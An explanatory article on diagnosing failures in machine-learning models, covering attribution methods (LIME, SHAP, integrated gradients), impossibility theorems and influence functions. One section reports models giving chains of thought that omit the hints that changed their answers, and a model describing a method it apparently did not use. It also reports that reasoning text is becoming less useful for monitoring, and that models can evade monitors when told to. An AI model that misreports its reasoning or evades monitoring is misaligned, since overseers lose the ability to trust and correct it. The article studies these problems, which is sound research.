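# Explaining and diagnosing failures in models that learn their own features

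## What changes when a model learns its own features

Explainability is the branch of machine learning that studies why a model produced a particular output. Engineers use explanations to find and fix faults, and doctors, auditors or customers may use them to decide how far to trust a system. How hard a model is to explain depends a good deal on whether people chose its features or the model learned them. A small statistical model takes in quantities that people selected, such as a patient's age, and an analyst can describe its behaviour in terms of those quantities. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in fragments of text and forms internal patterns during training that nobody chose or labelled.

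### A risk model with named inputs

The usual example of a model that people can read comes from pneumonia research. In the mid-1990s, a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which is a simple weighted sum of the inputs. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.) The project still rejected the networks because of what another system in the study had learned. That system wrote its results as plain rules, and one of those rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The networks had surely learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else they had learned.

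Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount this episode and then return to pneumonia data with a model that is both accurate and readable. Their dataset covers 14,199 patients, with 46 inputs for each, among them age, asthma, heart rate, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. If p is the probability of death, the model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

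Each fⱼ is a curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a coloured map for a pair of inputs. The fitting procedure kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for 56 terms in all. To follow a prediction, a reader looks up the patient's value on each curve, adds the heights to the baseline β₀ and converts the sum to a probability. The baseline is about −2.2, or a 10% chance of death. Age adds roughly 0.35 for a patient of 86, so if the other terms cancel out, that patient's estimated risk is a little under 14%. The model reached an AUC of 0.857 and scored higher than every other model that Caruana and colleagues tried on these data, though by less than 0.02.

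The model also learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that fewer of them died than other patients. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, it would take away the treatment that had produced the low death rate. Since asthma has its own graph, a doctor can quickly see that the graph wrongly shows asthma lowering the risk. The doctor can then delete the term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change the average prediction.

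The graph shows only an association. The intensive care explanation came from people who knew how hospitals treat asthma, and Caruana and colleagues warn that all their curves are based on correlation. They found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the predicted risk. They suspect the same explanation and recommend further investigation before anyone edits those terms. An accuracy test would not have exposed the asthma fault, because the test patients came from the same records and had received the same care, so the rule improves predictions for them too.

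Even named inputs can mislead. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, a code for "normal or not measured". Models also become harder to read as they grow. When Caruana and colleagues applied the method to hospital readmissions, the model had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms, so they showed only the top six terms for each of three patients.

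### How a language model works

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which rewrites them with the help of the lists for earlier tokens. The numbers at an intermediate layer are the model's activations. After the last layer comes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability of coming next is

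pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The pneumonia model's risk score is also a logit, but that model computes only one per patient, while a language model computes one for every token in its vocabulary each time it runs.

Training usually has several stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the numbers that define the layers) so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (Singh, Inala and colleagues, 2024) reserves the name "large language model" for systems with tens to hundreds of billions of parameters. The range has since widened, and the 12 publicly downloadable models tested in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) have from 7 to 685 billion. Fine-tuning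 continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Because the model produces the text for this last stage, a habit that arises there may have no source document for an investigator to look up.

The word "feature" means different things in the two settings. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses it for parts of the input, such as the pixels of an image or the tokens of a text. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) also uses it for patterns inside the network that form during training and represent some property of the text. Calling the first kind input features and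 the second kind learned features avoids confusion. Learned features come without labels, and listing the network's neurons does not identify them, because one feature may spread over many neurons and one neuron may take part in several unrelated features (Davies and Khakzar, 2024).

| | Pneumonia model | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Units of explanation | 46 inputs and 10 pairs of inputs | Tokens, training examples, learned features |
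| Where their meaning comes from | People chose and defined the inputs | Training forms the learned features; researchers try to name them afterwards |
| Training data | 9,847 patients | A vast body of text, often closed to outsiders |
| Output | One probability | A text, with a full set of logits behind every token |
| Typical failure | A wrong risk estimate | A bad habit, an invention, an unwanted action |

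The last two rows are harder to handle than they seem. An explanation of one logit accounts for only one token, but an invented legal case or a decision to delete a file takes many tokens, so an analyst has to decide which tokens, or which property of the whole text, to explain. That choice may change the explanation.

### Detection, diagnosis and repair

Detection establishes that a model fails, and on what. Diagnosis identifies a cause precisely enough that someone knows what to change and can check the diagnosis by making that change. Repair is the change itself. People often conflate the three, though each can succeed without the others.

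All three succeeded in one case from IBM. *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (Shbita, Gentile and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct model did badly at filling gaps in computer code. Its first attempt passed the tests on 15% of single-line gaps and 1.5% of gaps at random places. The code was mostly right, but the indentation was off. The training examples were programs cut at logical boundaries, so the missing middle seldom contained any indentation to learn from. The engineers cut the programs at random points instead and fine-tuned the model's base version on the new examples. The pass rates rose to 72% and 56%. This supports the diagnosis, but the extra training may also have helped. Separating the two effects would require a comparison model given the same amount of training on programs cut the old way.

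Another of their diagnoses is less convincing. A Granite model wrote correct GraphQL database queries only about 20% of the time, and the team suspected that it had seen too few of them in training. Accuracy rose to 96% when they added the test questions to the training data, but the model could have memorised the answers whatever caused the original errors. The increase to about 50% with 10,000 separate examples is more informative.

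Researchers can also repair a fault without diagnosing its cause. When an agent (a language model that operates software tools) invented the names of server components that did not exist, Shbita and colleagues reduced the problem by describing the tools more fully in the prompt, without needing to explain why the model invents names. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s knew several ways to repair the asthma fault in their neural networks, such as removing the asthma input or retraining without the asthma patients, but they had no way to detect faults that nobody had thought of.

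### Three questions about an output

People can understand the pneumonia model by reading it directly. According to *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), no comparable design is known for language models, and often the only tools available are post hoc, meaning that they explain a model after training. Some researchers try to train language models that are readable from the start. Zhang and colleagues sort the post hoc methods by the question each is meant to answer.

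The simplest way to find which part of the input produced the output is to remove or replace a word and measure how the logits change. But a word's effect depends on the other words around it. Shapley values, the best-known way to account for this, average a word's effect over many combinations of words.

To find which training examples produced a learned feature, researchers could in principle leave out each example in turn, retrain the model and compare it with the original. Retraining a large model once for every example would take too much compute, so they use estimates such as influence functions.

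Researchers can also look for the internal computation that produced an output by altering activations while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. They can choose what to alter using sparse autoencoders, a second kind of network that splits activations into candidate learned features.

The same failure can have a true answer to each question, but some answers are more useful than others. For the indentation fault, the relevant input was the code around the gap, and some pattern in the activations must have led to the missing spaces, but the engineers needed to know about the cuts in the training data. Researchers have studied the question about training data least. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found data attribution in 2% of the papers, input attribution in 18%,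 and mechanistic interpretability, the study of internal computations, in 19%.

All these methods return a score whether or not they have found the cause, so the scores need a control. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes one in its study of a model that looks for security holes in code. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations, found a direction that correlated with spotting a vulnerability. Neutralising that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while neutralising random directions changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. Disturbing the model at all would therefore be expected to produce a third or more of the raw effect.

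### Why reasoning text needs checking

Reading what the model wrote before its answer seems to be a shortcut around all this. When asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, a current model will typically calculate the hypotenuse as √169 = 13 cm, add up the sides and then answer 30 cm. This reasoning text is called a chain of thought. It may well help produce the answer, because the model takes its earlier tokens as input when it generates the next ones.

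Still, a chain of thought is the model's own account of its reasoning, and training does not make that account reliable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that training evaluates the answer, which a model can reach without following the steps it wrote. Many researchers rely on the text anyway. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 217 of them relied on it as a true account of the model's computation.

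In the standard test, experimenters add a hint suggesting an answer to a multiple-choice question, keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer, and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Across the 12 models Young tested, the rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. These figures are imprecise, since Young got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart by classifying the same 10,276 answers in three ways.

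Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can omit the hint and still be accurate in what it does say. They sampled many chains for each question. When the hint came from "a Stanford professor", one small model mentioned it in at least one of 16 chains in nearly 90% of cases. Two other models stayed below 50%, and sampling more chains hardly helped when the hint was in metadata or a visual mark. The objection seems right that an omission alone doesn't make a chain "unfaithful", but it offers little help to someone diagnosing a failure from a single chain, because the omitted cause is what that person needs to find.

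Researchers can sometimes compare a model's account of its reasoning with the computation inside it. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Inside the model, they found learned features that work like a lookup table (roughly, "add something near 36 to something near 60") alongside features that calculate. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. It gave this explanation on request, not in a chain of thought, but in both cases a fluent account of a method is weak evidence that the model used it.

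Which text an investigator reads also matters. Li and colleagues distinguish the raw reasoning from the summary a company may publish in its place, and from the explanation the user finally sees. A summary can omit hesitations and corrections that an investigator would want to see. Even the raw text may be getting less useful for oversight. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how useful the model's reasoning is for monitoring. OpenAI adds that its evidence that such models could evade monitors comes largely from tests that told the model to do so.

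### What different kinds of evidence can show

Claims about explanation methods rest on different kinds of support. A theorem applies to every model that meets its assumptions, including models nobody has built yet, and it can rule out a whole class of methods without experiments. But it doesn't establish whether a particular language model meets those assumptions or, if the theorem is about the worst case, how often that case occurs.

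In a planted-fault experiment, researchers deliberately train a defect into a model and then test whether a method can find it. The hint test applies the same logic to a single prompt. Because the researchers know the right diagnosis, they can count the method's hits and misses, which is hardly possible otherwise. But planted defects are somewhat artificial, and one from a short round of fine-tuning may be tidier and easier to find than one that developed over the whole of pretraining.

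Unlike planted faults, natural failures are ones that people actually encounter, but their causes are not known in advance, so there is no correct answer to check a diagnosis against. An investigator has to predict what a change would do if the diagnosis were right, then make the change and see whether the prediction holds. One such success probably counts for more than a high score on planted faults, but these successes are harder to combine because every failure is different.

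Developers have the best access to a model because they hold the training data, the earlier versions and the means to train it again. The IBM engineers could examine how the gap-filling examples had been made, while an outsider with the finished model would have seen only bad indentation. But developers also choose which cases to publish, and others can rarely repeat the work. A developer's report can show that an investigation once led to a lasting repair, though it seldom includes the number of investigations that failed.

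## What theory says about attributing an output to its inputs

Input attribution divides an output among the parts of the input, giving each part a number. The separate terms of the pneumonia model already provide this division. A neural network has no such terms, so analysts have to construct the division afterwards. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. All three are older than today's language models, but researchers still adapt them to explain what those models write.

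### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case. To explain how a model scored a text, the program deletes random sets of words, runs the model on each damaged copy and records the scores. It then fits a weighted sum to those scores, with one weight for the presence of each word. Copies that stay close to the original count for more. If f is the model, g the weighted sum, x the original text, z a damaged copy and z′ the list of which words z still contains, LIME looks for the g that minimises

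Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D measures the distance between texts, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. The term Ω(g) limits the explanation to a fixed number of words.

One example from Ribeiro and colleagues resembles the asthma fault. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" got 94% of held-out posts right, but LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. As with asthma, held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem. The attribution identified a suspect word, and counting that word in the training posts explained why the classifier relied on it.

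No theorem guarantees that LIME's weights are right. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well g predicts f on the damaged copies and showing the result to the user. The weights also depend on the choice of D and σ.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to model outputs under the name SHAP. The players are the inputs, and calculating their Shapley values requires knowing what the model would predict with only some of them.

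Suppose a risk score has two inputs, age and asthma. The score is 10 with no inputs, 20 with age alone, 6 with asthma alone, and 14 with both. Adding age raises the score by 10 if asthma has not yet been added and by 8 if it has, so the method averages the effect over both orders of adding the inputs.

| Order | Change from adding age | Change from adding asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 20 − 10 = +10 | 14 − 20 = −6 |
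| Asthma first | 14 − 6 = +8 | 6 − 10 = −4 |
| Average | +9 | −5 |

The two averages sum to 4, which is the change from 10 to 14. For any number of inputs, if N is the full set, n its size and v(S) the output with only the inputs in S, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

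Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that give each input one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three properties. The numbers sum to the output (here 10 + 9 − 5 = 14). An input that is absent from the case gets zero. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs, that input's number does not fall. They also show that a LIME-style fit returns exactly these values if each damaged copy that keeps s of the M inputs gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s inputs from M. Their program Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values with this weighted regression.

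The theorem takes v as given, but choosing v is difficult because most models cannot run with an input missing. SHAP defines v(S) as the average prediction given the inputs in S. Programs often simplify this by filling in the missing inputs as though they were independent of those in S. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent. In the example, "age alone" could mean the average prediction over real patients of that age, or over invented patients who combine that age with anybody's asthma status. Each version has its own Shapley values, and the uniqueness theorem holds for both.

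If the pneumonia model were purely additive, with no pair terms, and the program filled in missing inputs independently, the Shapley value of each input would be the height of its curve. SHAP would therefore reproduce the misleading asthma effect, and a doctor would still have to recognise it as misleading.

### What one number per word hides

In another example, the two inputs are the words "not" and "bad", and the score measures sentiment instead of risk. The score is 0 with neither word, −1 with "not" alone, −3 with "bad" alone, and +2 with both.

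| Order | Change from adding "not" | Change from adding "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" first | −1 − 0 = −1 | 2 − (−1) = +3 |
| "Bad" first | 2 − (−3) = +5 | −3 − 0 = −3 |
| Average | +2 | 0 |

The values sum correctly to 2, but a reader would probably conclude that "bad" had no effect, when deleting it lowers the score from +2 to −1. On their own the words contribute −1 and −3, so without any interaction the phrase would score −4. Its actual score is 6 points higher, and the Shapley formula gives each word half of that difference, so "bad" gets −3 + 3 = 0. The positive meaning comes from the combination of the words, which a list with one number per word can't show separately.

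### Integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one input number changes slightly. Gradients are cheap to compute for a neural network, but Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how they can mislead. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the whole output. Their method, integrated gradients, therefore collects gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

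IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the baseline is 0. The gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. For images, the usual baseline is a black picture. For text, it can be zeros in place of each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model.

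The attributions from integrated gradients sum to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Two networks that always give the same outputs get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. An input that never affects the output gets an attribution of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only integrated gradients satisfies these and similar conditions, but other researchers found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, have since given four corrected sets of conditions. Within a class of attribution methods, only integrated gradients satisfies each set.

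Even sound uniqueness theorems leave a choice between methods. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline sets both to 0, and the actual inputs are 1 and 3. Along the straight line from the baseline to the actual inputs, the first input is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients gives it the entire output of 1. The Shapley values are ½ each, because neither input raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Integrated gradients would be more useful to an engineer deciding which input to increase, and Shapley values to one checking whether both inputs were necessary.

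### Choices that a language model forces

A prompt may contain thousands of tokens and the answer hundreds, so an analyst has far more to decide than with a patient record. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that attribution scores for a language model have no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies what the scores explain and what the method holds constant.

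Attributing an output to its inputs first requires choosing what counts as one input. In *TABSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) study a language model that classifies table rows written out as fields such as "age:50". They delete whole fields, because deleting only the token "5" would make the model respond to an age of 0. With 14 fields there are 16,384 possible subsets, and they sample at most 800, so their scores only approximate Shapley values.

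In free text the boundaries between units are less obvious. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o mini had to say whether a restaurant suited a customer. The restaurant served only steak tartare, and the customer did not eat raw meat. The model correctly advised against the restaurant. Attribution by sentence put the most weight on the two relevant sentences, but did not show whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the only dish. When the user split the sentences into phrases, the relevant phrases received high scores, and a measure of how well the ranking predicted the effect of deleting text rose from 0.77 to 0.96. This is a single example, but it shows that attribution to coarse units can identify the relevant text without showing which details in it the model used.

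The analyst also has to choose what replaces the removed input. Deleting a word can produce an unnatural sentence, and the model's output may change because of the odd wording as well as the missing information. Integrated gradients has a similar problem, because the line from a zero embedding to a real one passes through points that correspond to no token. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes replacing one place name with others, which keeps the sentence plausible. The score then measures the effect of naming this place instead of another, not the effect of naming a place at all.

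Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a replacement by using all of them. If p is the prompt and r the response, the score of the token at position μ is

A_μ = log [ P(r | p) / P(r | p without the value at μ) ]

To calculate the denominator, Shilpika and colleagues put every token in the vocabulary at position μ in turn and weight each result by that token's probability given the rest of the prompt. A score near zero means the response would have been about as likely without knowing the token. This method handles a missing token more carefully than deleting it does, but it requires running the model for every vocabulary entry at every position. According to Mindful Modeler, GPT-5's vocabulary has about 200,000 entries. Shilpika and colleagues tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on seven short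 prompts.

The analyst must also choose which output to explain. Nguyen found that even for a single token, the ranking of the prompt tokens depends on whether the target is the token's logit, its probability or the logarithm of that probability. He applied integrated gradients to OLMoE, an openly available model, on 120 factual questions. The rank correlations between the three targets' rankings were only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Unlike the logit, the probability also depends on the logits of all competing tokens. If the right answer is known, an analyst can instead explain why the model gave the wrong token a higher logit than the right one, which is called contrastive attribution.

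To attribute a whole answer to its inputs, one can score the joint probability of the original text, as Shilpika and colleagues do, or check whether the answer has a particular property. Boyle and colleagues check for a property, such as containing the word "no", by sampling ten responses for each altered prompt and counting how many have it. This second method seems better suited to debugging an invented fact, since the person debugging usually cares about the property and not the exact wording, but its results depend on the rule that judges the responses.

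A separate difficulty is that attribution also credits earlier parts of the answer. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", "Le chien est" helps to predict "noir", so an attribution over the full context gives those words much of the credit, even though the meaning comes from "black". In Nguyen's experiment, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution, and the user's question received 25%. Another 10% went to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and 36% to formatting tokens, many of which carry no content.

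When most of the credit for an invented fact in a summary falls on the summary's preceding words, the source document may still have played a role. An analyst could wrongly rule out the document and adjust how the model generates text, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. To measure the document's role, the analyst has to hold the earlier words of the summary fixed and divide the credit among the document's words alone. When Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed in this way, the new ranking of the prompt tokens correlated with the earlier one at only 0.63, and nearly half of the top five changed.

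Computation and access to the model limit which of these methods can be used. Mindful Modeler estimates that Shapley values take a couple of hundred model calls or more for each explained token. CafGa's standard setting allows up to 2,048 altered prompts plus two for each unit, so a prompt with 100 units could need 2,248 altered prompts, or 22,480 responses if each is sampled ten times. In interactive use the program stops earlier. Integrated gradients needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations, but it requires access to the model's internals. Customers of a closed model may not even get probabilities, in which case they can only notice changes large enough to alter the most likely token.

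### Finding interactions with fewer calls

Scoring groups of words as well as single words would solve the "not bad" problem, but 100 words contain about 75 million groups of five, too many to test. *SPEX* (2025) and its successor ProxySPEX make the search feasible by assuming that only a few groups matter.

Both use a Fourier transform, which rewrites the table of outputs as a sum of effects, one for each group of inputs. If f(S) is the output when only the words in S remain, the coefficient of a group T is

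F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| f(S)

where the sum runs over all subsets S of the n words. For "not bad" the coefficients are −1 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 1.5 for the pair. The pair has the largest coefficient, so the interaction is now visible. Shapley values follow from the coefficients by simple formulas. With two words, each word's value is −2 times its own coefficient, which gives +2 and 0 as before, and the coefficient of the pair drops out entirely.

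Computing every coefficient exactly would take 2ⁿ model calls, but if almost all the coefficients are close to zero, a well-chosen sample of calls is enough to find the large ones. With 100 inputs, SPEX needs about 20,000 calls to find interactions among up to five of them. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needed about a tenth as many calls as SPEX in tests on sentiment and image captions. It also uses the fact that when a group of inputs has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In 20 samples from each task, over 80% of the groups formed by dropping one input from the strongest interactions were also among the strongest.

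ProxySPEX masks random subsets of the words and records the language model's outputs. It then trains gradient boosted trees on those records to approximate the model. This standard method adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. ProxySPEX can calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, without running the language model again, and it keeps only the largest. About 200 were enough in the two tasks. On average, the resulting approximation predicted the model's outputs on new masked texts roughly 15% to 25% better than a method with one weight per word.

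The shortcut saves model calls, but long inputs still need many. For a 256-word film review, the smallest number used in the main comparison is 4,096. The shortcut may also miss some interactions. If two words had no effect separately but a large one together, the trees would have no single-word effect to lead them to the pair. Even in "not bad", only one of the two single words has a nonzero coefficient. Butler and colleagues also measure success on texts with about half the words masked, so a good score shows that the stand-in predicts the model on damaged text, and the model may treat ordinary prose differently.

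### What the impossibility theorems rule out

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. A rejected loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital might want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of attribution methods cannot guarantee better answers to such questions than random guessing.

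Suppose a loan score depends only on income, and is 0.2 at the baseline income and 0.5 at the applicant's income. A complete method must attribute the full +0.3 difference to income, because income is the only input. But if the applicant earned slightly more, the score could rise or fall. The attribution is +0.3 in either case, so the applicant cannot use it to tell which would happen.

The general theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, then each input's attribution depends only on its own curve. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around its current value, with a baseline that reaches beyond that neighbourhood, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple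 bends elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks are. Under these conditions, for any attribution and any behaviour near the case, some model in the class has both.

It follows that no rule for reading the attributions can be reliable. Suppose a rule is meant to flag models whose score falls as income rises. Its lowest hit rate across such models can't exceed its highest false-alarm rate across models whose score rises with income, so in the worst case it does no better than a coin toss. In particular, a positive attribution does not imply that increasing the input raises the output, and a zero attribution does not imply that the output does not depend on the input.

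This result describes the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that attributions are more reliable for real models. For a family of very simple curves, they prove that the sign of the attribution is wrong for more than a quarter of the models. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and tested whether attributions revealed how the output responded to moderate changes in an input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The experiments support the theorem's relevance to trained models, but the networks were small and none was a language model, so the question remains open for systems like Claude.

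The theorems still allow several ways to attribute an output to its inputs. If the model is linear, the standard methods recover its behaviour exactly. For a small enough change to the input, the gradient gives the right answer. An analyst can also always change the input and run the model again. In one example with ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the models that respond noticeably to a small change, with no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change faster than a known rate. The required number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this method is practical for a short list of suspected inputs but not for every word of a long prompt.

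The theorem concerns inputs with many possible values, so it does not directly limit what Shapley values can reveal about deleting words, which are either present or absent. The zero for "bad" is still a reason for caution. Integrated gradients on embeddings fits the theorem's setting better, but there the method may not be complete, meaning that its attributions may not add up to the change in output. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many blocks, and the selection changes abruptly as the embedding moves along the line from the baseline. Nguyen found that the attributions missed the change in output by a median of 47% even with 200 steps. Holding the selection fixed cut the error to 17%. If the method is not complete, the theorem does not apply to it, but that is no evidence that the method works.

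*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring each input separately fails even on very simple functions when some inputs are correlated, and that scoring groups of inputs can work in those cases. This fits the "not bad" example, though a person or an algorithm still has to find the right groups.

### When methods disagree

In practice, two methods applied to the same output often produce different explanations. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two engineers using different methods to diagnose the same output might therefore investigate quite different inputs.

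Two attribution methods can disagree even when both are calculated correctly, as integrated gradients and Shapley values do when the output is the smaller of two input numbers. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method builds in choices about the baseline, the path or the meaning of absence, and that researchers should report those choices with the scores. Agreement between methods does not confirm the scores either, since both methods may use the same unsuitable baseline.

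Mindful Modeler makes a similar point in defense of attribution. It argues that a language model is a classifier that chooses among the tokens of its vocabulary, so Shapley values mean the same thing for it as for any other classifier. They measure how much the presence of a token raised or lowered the probability of an output, compared with a stated alternative and averaged over many combinations of tokens. The post does not discuss the impossibility theorems, but they don't undermine its argument because they concern a different question. Some evidence suggests that attribution scores are useful for the question about removal. On OLMoE, deleting tokens in the order given by integrated gradients affected the output more than deleting them at random for 91% of the explained tokens, even though completeness failed.

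The defence seems right but incomplete, because a diagnosis has to predict the effect of a particular repair. An engineer who wants to know the effect of deleting or rewording a passage can make the change and look at the new answer, which is more direct than any average over combinations. Attribution is then most useful for choosing which of many passages to try first.

Shilpika and colleagues gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama model a text labelled "Passage", followed by a question about when the Cassini space probe was launched. The answer contained the correct year but was garbled. The model splits "Passage" into two tokens, and the second, "age", had a negative score, which means that other tokens in its place would have made the garbled answer more likely. One candidate was "entence", so they changed the label to "Sentence", and the model gave a more coherent answer. It gave the same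 answer when they replaced only the second token, making the non-word "Passentence". They had picked out the label from the score, and the reruns showed that changing it helped. They also infer that the "Passage" format was unusual in the model's training data, but confirming that would require looking at the data.

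## Tracing an output to training examples: theory and retraining tests

It was unclear from the garbled Cassini answer whether the training data included enough examples of the "Passage" format. Training-data attribution addresses such questions by estimating how much each training example contributed to an output. These estimates can be very useful to engineers, as the indentation fault showed, because engineers can change the training data. But the estimates are hard to verify, since the obvious check is to train the model again.

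### Similar examples and retraining without one

A small system can explain a prediction by showing the case's nearest neighbours, the training examples most similar to it. For the pneumonia model, these would be past patients with similar records. The system can also show prototypes, a few typical cases that represent a larger group. If the records included treatment, a doctor looking at asthma patients who survived might notice that most had gone to intensive care, which the asthma graph does not show.

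But a neighbour that resembles the case may still have had little effect on the model, or the opposite effect from what a reader would expect. The exact test of an example's effect is to retrain the model without it. Repeating this for every example is feasible with 9,847 training patients and a small model, but not with a language model.

### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an older idea from statistics to estimate the result without retraining. Let L(z, θ) be the loss, a number that measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on example z. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss over n examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

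(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At a minimum the slope is zero. The extra term adds a slope of ε∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, so the parameters have to move until the slope of the average loss cancels it. How far they move depends on the Hessian H, a table of how quickly each slope changes as each parameter changes. For a small ε, H times the movement must equal −ε∇L(z), which gives

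dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The loss on a test case changes by its own gradient times this movement:

dL(z_test)/dε = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Removing z means changing its weight by −1/n, so the two minus signs cancel:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive result means that removing z would raise the test loss, so z was helpful. Sign conventions differ between papers. Koh and Liang report the derivative, which is negative for a helpful example, while *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign so that helpful examples have positive scores.

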